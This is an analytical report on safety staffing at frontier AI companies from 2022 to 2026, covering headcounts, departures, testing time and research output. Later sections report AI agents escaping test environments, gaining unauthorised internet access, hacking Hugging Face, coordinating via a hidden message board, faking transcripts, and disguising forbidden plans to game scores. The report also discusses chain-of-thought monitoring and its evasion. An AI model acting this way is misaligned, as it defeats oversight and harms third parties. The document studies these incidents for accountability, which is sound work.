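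The other teams are harder to judge. If Anthropic grew steadily, it would have had about 800 staff at the end of 2024. The "Shallow review" estimated that 10 to 50 people worked in its alignment groups, and the red team had 11. Together they would be 3 to 8 per cent of staff, excluding interpretability researchers. The census figure of 40 for 2025 would be less than 2 per cent. That would be a steep fall, but different people made the two estimates and, according to the census, 40 may be too low.

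By September 2026, Anthropic would have needed 92 to 106 people in the narrow count to keep the share it had at the end of 2025. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether it had that many.

### The broad count

OpenAI's safety staff has grown much faster by the broad count than by the narrow one. Safety Systems had about 80 people in late 2024, or up to 96 with the remaining AGI safety staff. In May 2026 Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, an increase of 110 to 150 per cent. OpenAI's total staff grew by about 200 per cent over the same period, so the broad share fell from 5 or 6 per cent to about 4.4 per cent, a far smaller fall than the narrow share's in 2024.

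Kolter may have included groups that the earlier count left out, such as the investigations team. If so, the real growth in safety staff was slower and their share of employees fell further. OpenAI was also bigger in May than in March, the date of its latest headcount. If it reaches 8,000 employees, 200 safety staff would be 2.5 per cent of the total, and it would need about 356 to keep the share at 4.4 per cent.

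The range for 2023 is wide because it depends on how many of the hundred or more people who took over practical alignment that year count as safety staff. If all of them do, OpenAI's broad share was about 17 per cent and later fell by almost three-quarters. If none do, the share may hardly have changed.

There is only an upper limit for the number of safety staff at Anthropic. According to a summary of Olson's column on safety headcounts, four companies had 373 safety staff, around 200 of them at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore had at most about 173, or between 3 and 9 per cent of its staff, depending on how many people worked there when Olson made the estimate. The true figure is probably well below that, since the 173 also includes safety staff at two other companies.

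### Research staff as the denominator

OpenAI and Anthropic have hired heavily in sales, which lowers safety staff's share of the workforce without reducing the number of researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, compared the companies' openings in early March 2026 with those a year earlier. Sales and related jobs had risen from 18 to 28 per cent of openings at OpenAI and from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic. Research made up only 7 per cent of openings at OpenAI and 12 per cent at Anthropic.

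A fairer comparison may be with research staff alone. If R is the number of researchers, then:

S / R = (S / N) ÷ (R / N)

For OpenAI's alignment researchers in 2022, this raises the share from about 10 per cent to about 21.

Measuring safety staff as a share of researchers, rather than of all employees, removes the effect of sales hiring, but OpenAI's share still very likely fell in 2024. Departures cut Kokotajlo's count of safety staff by 47 per cent, so the share could have held steady only if the number of researchers had also fallen by 47 per cent. That is very unlikely at a company that doubled in size.

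For later years, the job openings give a rough ceiling on the share of each company's researchers who work on safety. Both companies began as research organizations, so researchers probably make up more of their existing staff than of their openings. If researchers were only 12 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's, the census figures of 40 and 15 would be 15 to 17 per cent of Anthropic's researchers and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. If researchers were a quarter of staff, the shares would be about 7 to 8 per cent at Anthropic and 2 per cent at OpenAI.

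These figures are calculated from job openings, and Denain and Hutcheson caution that one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. But the gap between the companies remains under any assumption that they have similar proportions of researchers.

Measuring safety staff against research staff instead of total headcount matters less for Google DeepMind, because Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini. Researchers therefore make up a larger share of DeepMind's headcount than of OpenAI's, so its safety share of total headcount should look higher even if the two companies have the same ratio of safety staff to researchers.

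At Meta, the proportion of safety staff depends heavily on which group they are compared with. Five safety staff made up less than 0.8 per cent of its AI divisions in 2025. TBD Lab, which trains Meta's main models, has several dozen members. If it had 50, the five safety staff would be equal to about 10 per cent of the lab's size.

xAI has the opposite problem, because many of its workers were tutors who rated Grok's answers. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for such data work at xAI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated labelling jobs. If a tenth of 2,000 workers were researchers and engineers, three safety staff would be 1.5 per cent of them instead of 0.15.

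### Growth across the whole field

A LessWrong reader compared the census's 21 per cent annual growth in safety staff with 30 to 40 per cent for AI capabilities. The reader based the second figure on three facts: OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and the number of machine learning papers published each year had been doubling every two years.

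Tenfold growth in four years is about 78 per cent a year, threefold growth over the same period is 32 per cent, and doubling every two years is 41 per cent. The reader's guess fits the papers and the minimum for Anthropic and DeepMind, but it is less than half OpenAI's rate. The company totals also include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, who do not work on capabilities.

The 21 per cent figure is also a poor measure of any one company, because it reflects only the founding and closing of organizations. Comparing it with the 35 per cent figure would miss OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024.

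### What companies told the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices and sends them a survey. The institute asks companies for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers on each technical safety team, counting each person once, in their main team. If companies answered, their figures would settle many of the disagreements between outside estimates.

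Only two companies have given numbers. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI reported three people on an AI safety team and one on product safety, close to the Washington Post's figure of two or three. The three on the AI safety team also worked on preventing jailbreaks and building filters, so they may not all belong in a narrow count of safety staff.

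The other is Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI. It declined to answer in July 2025 because it considered the matter confidential, then gave a figure of 20 to 30 for the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It answered "10+" for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
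| OpenAI | No number | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number |
| Anthropic | | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number |
| Google DeepMind | | | |
| Meta | | | Two teams named, no number |
| xAI | 3 + 1 | | Did not take part |
| Z.ai | Declined | 20–30 | 10+ |

Z.ai's two answers covered different groups, so they do not show that it cut its safety staff by half. The first covered three teams, including the one that trains finished models, while the second covered only a "Safety Center" that works on current products. The figure "10+" could also mean 25.

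OpenAI listed seven groups and projects in December 2025, including one called "Automating Alignment", so some version of Superalignment's main research continued. In 2026 it listed the same seven and Preparedness. Both lists give only names, so they can't be used to tell how many people work in each group.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five of the nine companies in the latest edition completed the survey and that xAI did not. The institute's reviewers wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and urged it to build one. Their judgement is based partly on xAI's failure to respond, though its answer a year earlier would have done little to reassure them.

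Staff numbers have little direct effect on the grades, because none of the latest index's 37 indicators is a headcount. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, without saying how many people it employs on safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. If he is right, grading the staffing answer might persuade more of them to give a number.

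### How much would be enough

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers have called for one third of AI research budgets to go to safety, far more than anything in the table. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power would also fall short, even on the most generous reading.

A share of a budget is also very different from a share of staff. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend more than $15 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $5 million for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. Suppose a research division spends nine dollars on compute for every dollar on pay. If a third of its researchers worked on safety but used almost no compute, safety would receive about 3 per cent of the budget. The division could come much closer to the target by giving a small safety team a third of its chips.

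By Hilton's figures, OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers and 15 policy researchers in August 2022, together 31 per cent of its research staff. Some of the policy researchers probably worked on subjects other than safety, and nobody has published the budget for this work. Still, a company near the frontier could evidently employ roughly a third of its researchers in alignment and policy, at least before it had a popular product to sell.

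Keeping the share of staff working on safety constant is a more modest standard, but it assumes that the starting share was right. OpenAI's 3.9 per cent at the start of 2024 resulted from earlier hiring decisions, and nobody had shown that it was enough.

A deeper objection is that a company's need for basic safety research does not grow with its headcount. In the discussion of the LessWrong census, its author made a similar point by contrasting the roughly 400,000 people who worked on the Apollo programme with the one person who discovered the law of gravitation. He thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. Another participant replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

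The objection is much weaker for testing and oversight, where the work grows with the company's output. Olson noted that Anthropic said it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. That spring, its reviewers could not keep up with its new training environments, regardless of their share of its workforce.

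## Why safety teams grew and then split, shrank or spread

In 2024 OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff, while Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by more than a third. Pressure that affected every company equally can't explain both changes. Five possible explanations predict different patterns, but none fits every company.

| Explanation | Prediction | Best fit | Clearest exception |
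|---|---|---|---|
| Fading public attention | A similar fall at every company at about the same time | Weak everywhere | Google DeepMind kept hiring |
| OpenAI's board crisis | A fall at OpenAI alone | OpenAI in 2024 | Meta's closures and cuts |
| Competition for compute and product speed | The largest losses where chips are scarcest and releases most frequent | OpenAI in 2024 | Anthropic, with many launches and no known wave of resignations |
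| A labour market for safety researchers | People change employer while the total holds | Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic | Meta's cuts to risk reviewers |
| Movement of safety work into products | A falling narrow count and a rising broad one | OpenAI from 2024 to 2026 | Google DeepMind's growing narrow count |

Several of these causes probably acted together at OpenAI. Researchers may have been unhappy about a shortage of chips, concluded from the board crisis that things would not improve, and found it easy to leave because they could get a job at Anthropic.

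### Public attention

Newspapers wrote a lot about catastrophic AI risk in 2023. A search of the news database Nexis on 8 June that year found more than 2,000 articles on AI and "existential risk", according to a University of Nottingham blog post. An article in The Conversation traced newspaper stories about the apocalypse over several decades, and 2023 was the first year in which more of them mentioned AI than nuclear dangers.

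Someone would have to repeat those searches for later years to show that interest then faded. Google searches for "AI safety" and "AI risk" were growing steadily in 2025, with an unexplained jump from early June to the start of August. But Google publishes only relative volumes, so steady growth from a low base could still mean that few people were searching. To give a sense of scale without absolute numbers, *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compared searches about AI with searches for Taylor Swift.

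Polls would be a better measure if they repeated the same question. In April 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent of US adults felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. That result covers only one date, and feeling a lack of control over AI is different from fearing that it will cause a catastrophe.

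Governments' attention changed. Safety was the main subject of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues credited that meeting and the follow-up summit in Seoul with safety commitments from leading companies, an International AI Safety Report, and a declaration that nearly 30 countries and the European Union signed.

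France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) called the new focus on competition and economic growth a significant change in policymaking. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance gave the Trump administration's first public speech devoted to AI. An interviewee at Stanford HAI saw the speech as part of a shift in American policy. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford agreed that the mood had changed since the Bletchley summit but predicted that it "will shift again".

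Safety hiring at these companies did not track the international AI summits. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and its small superintelligence safety group appeared only after the Paris summit in February 2025. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for research scientists and engineers to join its AGI safety team and expected to keep hiring later in the year.

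DeepMind was recruiting in 2025 and Anthropic's red team was growing, though safety staffing would have generally declined that year if companies had followed the public mood with a delay of several months. Such a delay may be plausible, since budgets and recruitment take time. The summits may have influenced documents more than staffing. xAI dated the first draft of its risk framework 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and Meta published its framework that month.

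Attention to AI risk explains the growth of safety teams in 2023 better than it explains their later losses. OpenAI announced Superalignment five weeks after the public statement on extinction risk, and it presented Preparedness as part of its contribution to the Bletchley summit.

### The board crisis

If the failed attempt to dismiss Altman made safety teams shrink, the effect should appear only at OpenAI, and only OpenAI seems to have had a wave of safety resignations in 2024. The timing also fits, because most of Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's trouble getting chips worsened after the attempt.

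However, any other problem specific to OpenAI would produce the same pattern. Kokotajlo told Vox, in a statement Kahn repeats, that he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders, which suggests that no single event made him leave. One of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

The crisis also does little to explain what OpenAI did in 2026. Both leaders of Superalignment had left two years earlier, and the reported break-up of Preparedness came as the company was getting ready to go public. The Next Web reported that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video app. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed that summer's personnel changes to strategy more than to the industry's usual turnover. The departures included the chief revenue officer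 as well as the heads of safety and ethics, so OpenAI may have reorganized its safety staff as part of a broader overhaul.

### Chips and product launches

Competition for compute should hurt safety teams most at companies where chips are scarcest. OpenAI's alignment researchers complained of a compute shortage and left. By contrast, Shah said Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was short of people, not compute, and the team grew.

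Nobody publishes a comparable measure of computing scarcity for all five companies, so this test relies mainly on two. OpenAI's total computing capacity tripled in 2024, and the researchers left while the company had more chips than ever, so their complaint was about how managers divided the chips.

The evidence linking product speed to departures is weaker. Anthropic launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026 and does not appear to have had a wave of safety resignations. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, but it had very few safety staff who could leave. A company in a hurry may never hire safety staff, and departure counts would not reflect that.

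On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of safety concerns about its cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent and the allotment to other classes rose by 17.2 per cent, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

The two percentages have different bases. They would cancel exactly if Astra-class models had been using about 23 per cent of the combined total:

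0.592 × 0.225 ≈ 0.172 × 0.775 ≈ 0.133

If Astra-class models had been using more than that, OpenAI's total use fell. Either way, the company quickly gave more chips to other models. It is unclear from the figures whether safety work gained, because researchers' use of a model for alignment can't be inferred from its class. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company was giving safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new environments. Superalignment could not get that kind of priority in 2024, which suggests that scarcity matters less than what managers are worried about.

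### Researchers changing employers

If safety researchers mostly changed employers, one company's loss should be another's gain. In the first eight months of 2024 the total probably did hold. Kokotajlo's count gives a loss of 14 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind's AGI team gained between 8 and 14 people, and at least five of those who left OpenAI joined Anthropic:

−14 + (8 to 14) + 5 = −1 to +5

Some of the five may not have arrived by August. But the sum leaves out OpenAI's new recruits and everyone Anthropic hired from elsewhere, so the true change was probably more positive.

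A steady total doesn't prove that the same people moved between companies. None of the OpenAI staff whose next jobs are known went to Google DeepMind, so DeepMind's team must have recruited mostly from elsewhere. Kokotajlo went into forecasting and Aschenbrenner into investment, so neither still counts toward the frontier developers' totals.

The labour market also doesn't explain the direction of the moves. In 2024 nearly all the known moves between the two companies were from OpenAI to Anthropic, so people must have had a reason to leave OpenAI or to prefer Anthropic. By early 2026 the moves looked more like ordinary competition for staff, with Andrea Vallone moving to Anthropic in January and Dylan Scandinaro moving to OpenAI in February.

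The explanation does not fit Meta if safety staff are counted broadly, because the company cut the jobs of more than 100 people who reviewed risks and did not lose them to a rival. xAI's team was so small that one or two people joining or leaving could produce almost any pattern.

### Safety work inside products

Integration should lower the narrow count and raise the broad count. Among the five companies, both seem to have happened only at OpenAI, with the narrow count falling in 2024 and estimates of the broad count at least doubling by 2026.

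Even there, the order of events doesn't fit this explanation well, because Superalignment's leaders resigned before OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. Altman and Brockman described a change of emphasis in their reply to Leike's resignation, which Kahn summarized as much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. This helps explain why OpenAI did not rebuild the team, but not why its leaders left. In 2026 Brockman again promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

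Google DeepMind moved safety work into its products without shrinking its specialist team, at least up to August 2024. In 2025 it was forming an Applied Interpretability group within the AGI safety team, to use information from inside models to make products safer. The group's members would work on current products but still belong in the narrow count.

Meta's record is almost the opposite of the prediction. Its broad count fell in 2025 when the company cut risk review, while its narrow count rose from no identifiable team to about five people. At Anthropic, both counts probably rose.

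Some safety work has spread beyond the companies' own staff. Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team had advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. The Next Web reported that in April 2026 OpenAI launched a fellowship for external researchers to do independent safety work at the company. These outside researchers would not appear in either company's count of safety staff.

### After the incidents of July 2026

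Attention returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic reported incidents of its own. House Democrats demanded answers from both companies. In a later letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office called it troubling that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. The companies mainly announced monitoring and security controls, and none of the five appears to have reported an increase in its narrow count since July. If attention drives safety hiring, that count should have risen across the industry.

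Some researchers saw the attack on Hugging Face as a cybersecurity failure that better containment could prevent, while others blamed the way OpenAI had trained its models, according to RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026). Companies need security engineers to improve containment and alignment researchers to change how models behave. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first treated the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

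OpenAI's response covered both problems but relied heavily on software. It isolated risky workloads, restricted their internet access and began applying its alignment techniques at more stages of training. It also expanded a monitoring system that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it covered. This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent promised to Superalignment. The company gave no staffing figures. It expects AI models to do most security work soon, so even a large expansion of monitoring might require few new people.

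These changes had other causes besides public attention. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Astra's cyber capabilities would have warranted stronger protection even if the public had never heard of the attack.

Some of the work covered by the narrow count did increase. In August OpenAI advertised for researchers to study the safety of self-improving AI, including how to supervise systems more capable than people. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, said that his job and those of many colleagues were shifting towards alignment, according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, published in the newsletter MTS. The narrow count excludes researchers who still divide their time between alignment and other work.

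Other companies had started some of their apparent responses before OpenAI's disclosure. Google DeepMind advertised for AGI safety engineers on 22 July, a day after the disclosure, so it had almost certainly planned the hiring beforehand. Anthropic had begun transferring engineers to security work in April.

Anthropic's later measures resembled OpenAI's. It paused some training to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that the new system blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. Meta delayed its Muse launch for safety checks and xAI had been advertising for safety staff, but neither gave figures that would show a rise after July.

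The attention also led OpenAI to advertise for people to explain its safety work to the public. Marketing Brew found several of these advertisements, including one for a job producing "evidence-backed safety impact retrospectives", which OpenAI later took down. Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, had advertised similar jobs in the preceding months. People in these jobs might make a company's safety work easier to understand, but neither count should include them.

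OpenAI also dismissed three safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organization OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information but did not disclose the details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

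Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which he said was part of his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email, using access she had asked its IT staff to remove. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whose account is right. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the dismissals were making current employees "afraid to speak". If that is true, OpenAI may find it harder to keep safety researchers while it is advertising for more.

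## What staffing changes did to testing and research

Testing and safety research have not closely tracked the number of safety staff. OpenAI reportedly spent six months testing GPT-4, before it had a Preparedness team to look for dangerous capabilities. By May 2024 it had that team, and OpenAI tested GPT-4o in nine days or less.

### Testing time

The nine-day figure comes from Meyer, who cites people familiar with the launch. The Washington Post put it at one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Both figures could describe the same tests, since nine calendar days include five to seven working days.

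Three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set a May launch date for GPT-4o. The company sent out invitations to the launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. A spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

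Both accounts could be true, because the staff may have finished every test on their list without having time to look into a strange result. The party invitations are more troubling than the number of days because they suggest managers did not expect the tests to change the date.

In the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, a White House spokeswoman responded that President Biden expected companies to keep their voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency. Those commitments did not specify how long the tests should last.

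OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Leike resigned, and most of the others who left in 2024 did so later, so the departures can't explain the rush, though it may have contributed to them. Meyer writes that Murati often had to settle arguments between researchers who put safety first and the company's commercial staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its newest models, including o3. The report was based on accounts from eight people, and the testers included both staff and groups that assess the models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

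The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that sources complained of too little time and insufficient resources for testing, and attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. A shortage of people could also have contributed, since OpenAI had already lost many safety researchers.

To fit the same number of hours of testing into one week instead of six months, OpenAI would have needed about 26 times as many testers, and nobody has suggested that it hired that many. The amount of useful testing probably fell by much less than a factor of 26, since software can now run many of the tests and the six months for GPT-4 may have included time spent fixing problems. A short final period would also be less worrying if a company tested throughout development, as Shah argues it should, and not just before each launch.

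Comparable figures for 2026 models do not seem to be public. Meta did not say how much of Muse's delay its tests took up. Outsiders can also infer less than they used to from the time between the end of training and a launch, because OpenAI now runs cyberattack tests on research models it never plans to release.

### Published research

The table combines each company's safety publication count from Arb Research's 2025 survey with an estimate of its technical safety staff from the LessWrong census of the same year. The census left out xAI, so the table uses the Washington Post's staff figure for that company.

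| Company | Estimated technical safety staff | Safety publications | Publications per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 21 | 0.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 14 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| xAI | 2–3 | 0 | 0 |

The companies rank in the same order by headcount and by research output, so headcount seems to predict output quite well. But the census used publications as evidence of staff numbers, so the match is partly circular.

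The census probably missed people at Meta and OpenAI who wrote safety papers but did not work on safety full time. That would explain why Meta's researchers appear more than twice as productive as Anthropic's in the last column.

Comparing OpenAI's output before and after it dissolved Superalignment would be more useful, but nobody seems to have counted its papers by the same rule for both periods. The 12 publications in the 2025 survey show that its safety research continued. In July 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of models that work unattended for hours or days. One had spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment so that it could upload code to GitHub, a software-sharing site, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on checking a model's actions one at a time.

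This is serious safety research, but it is about models that OpenAI already has, whereas Superalignment's weak-to-strong experiments were about models that did not yet exist. Counting papers would not show this change of subject.

Google DeepMind's team has published a great deal since 2024, including work on chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Shah and Farquhar argued that monitors can use this reasoning on hard tasks, because the model needs it to succeed and the text must therefore contain useful information. Many researchers had dismissed chain of thought as a safety tool because it often does not reflect how the model reached its answer, but Shah and Farquhar replied that this mostly happens on easy tasks. Their team tested the argument and found that models struggled to evade monitors on hard tasks.

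Shah and Farquhar believe this work helped change minds in the field, though that is their own impression. Any company can use a published method, so a safety team's output may do as much good at a rival company as at its own.

Papers are also an incomplete record of safety research, because companies keep some of it private. Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of their team's work on mitigations, the protections against dangerous uses of a model, is unpublished. As the team puts more effort into Google's products, it could do more for safety and publish less. Brundage left OpenAI partly because of limits on what he could publish.

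When researchers change employers, they publish their later work at the new company. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the AGI safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, co-wrote the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study is about automated alignment researchers, which were central to Superalignment's plan. It also came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so some of the people who worked on it may not be included in any count of the company's staff.

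### Fewer people with better tools

If AI systems can do much of the work, a small safety team might now achieve more than a large one could in 2023. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten common failures:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, meaning claims that the model's source does not support
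- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or satisfying the measure of success instead of the real goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small, freely available model. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code against the rules, which banned using test data or answers from stronger models. Each approved method then got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents shared their scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

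The researchers used several public tests for each failure. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they measured how much of a gap training had closed, here the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than a simple average would. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent overall instead of 50. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

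The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, however, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

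The size of the agents' lead on deception depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic reported that the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap, against an average of 20 per cent for six proposals by human researchers. But it also wrote that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best human proposal closed somewhere between 60 and 70 per cent.

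Chen and colleagues warned against treating the study as a contest. The human researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not improve it after seeing the results, while the agents had the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen's team read the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor", in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

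Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. The researchers each earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

Human guidance did not seem to help. Thirty runs started with an idea from one of the researchers and 30 started without one, and both groups did about equally well. For problems that someone has already learned to measure, a company could probably try many more fixes without hiring more people.

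### The same tools for capability research

AI agents can also run experiments that make models more capable. Anthropic raised this problem in April 2026, when it wrote that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors and asked whether the models could help alignment researchers as much.

Chen and colleagues gave a reason to expect less help from agents with alignment. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because training for each one took about half an hour and the tests already existed. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. Capability researchers usually get clear feedback sooner.

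The difference could be large. If AI does a share p of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job becomes faster by at most:

1 / (1 − p)

If AI could do 90 per cent of capability research but only 50 per cent of alignment research, capability research would become up to ten times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast. A company would then need five times as many alignment researchers to keep the old balance between the two. The percentages are invented, but they show how automation could give companies a reason to hire more safety staff even though each of them achieves more.

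People also still have to decide what counts as a good result. Agents can't improve a score on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI, for example, didn't create a test of how readily its models break into computer systems outside their task until after the models had attacked Hugging Face.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most cases were harmless reruns of the same method in hope of a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The researchers caught these cases partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic cautioned that future models might not.

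The agents also depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one technique from a 2023 paper. Without the survey of earlier work, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although this was tested only once. If human researchers published less, later agents would have less to build on.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 without most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, this had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to what Superalignment planned to do. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the same automated audit that produced the 65 per cent figure, so the figure may overstate how well aligned the Opus model became.

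### What the 2026 incident reports say about staffing

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cyberattack test. OpenAI described the causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. METR examined the models' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic reported separate incidents of its own.

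| Account | People | Process | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | No shortage named | Weak escalation of early warnings | Reasoning monitors not running on these tests |
| METR, Hugging Face attack | Not examined | Outside the agreed scope | Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined |
| Anthropic, its own incidents | No shortage named for these tests | Wrongly configured outside test environment | Mostly samples, read afterwards |

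OpenAI's staff noticed problems at least three times before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders to a security alert traced unusual activity to a cyberattack test and saw agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They repaired the system, and testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the attack.

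People were in place to see the warnings, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the hack.

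OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". OpenAI is responding mostly with changes to process, including clearer rules on which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test.

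Monitoring was the other main weakness. OpenAI had software that checked models' chains of thought for misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Extending monitoring to these tests would have required engineers' time and computing power, but perhaps not many more safety researchers.

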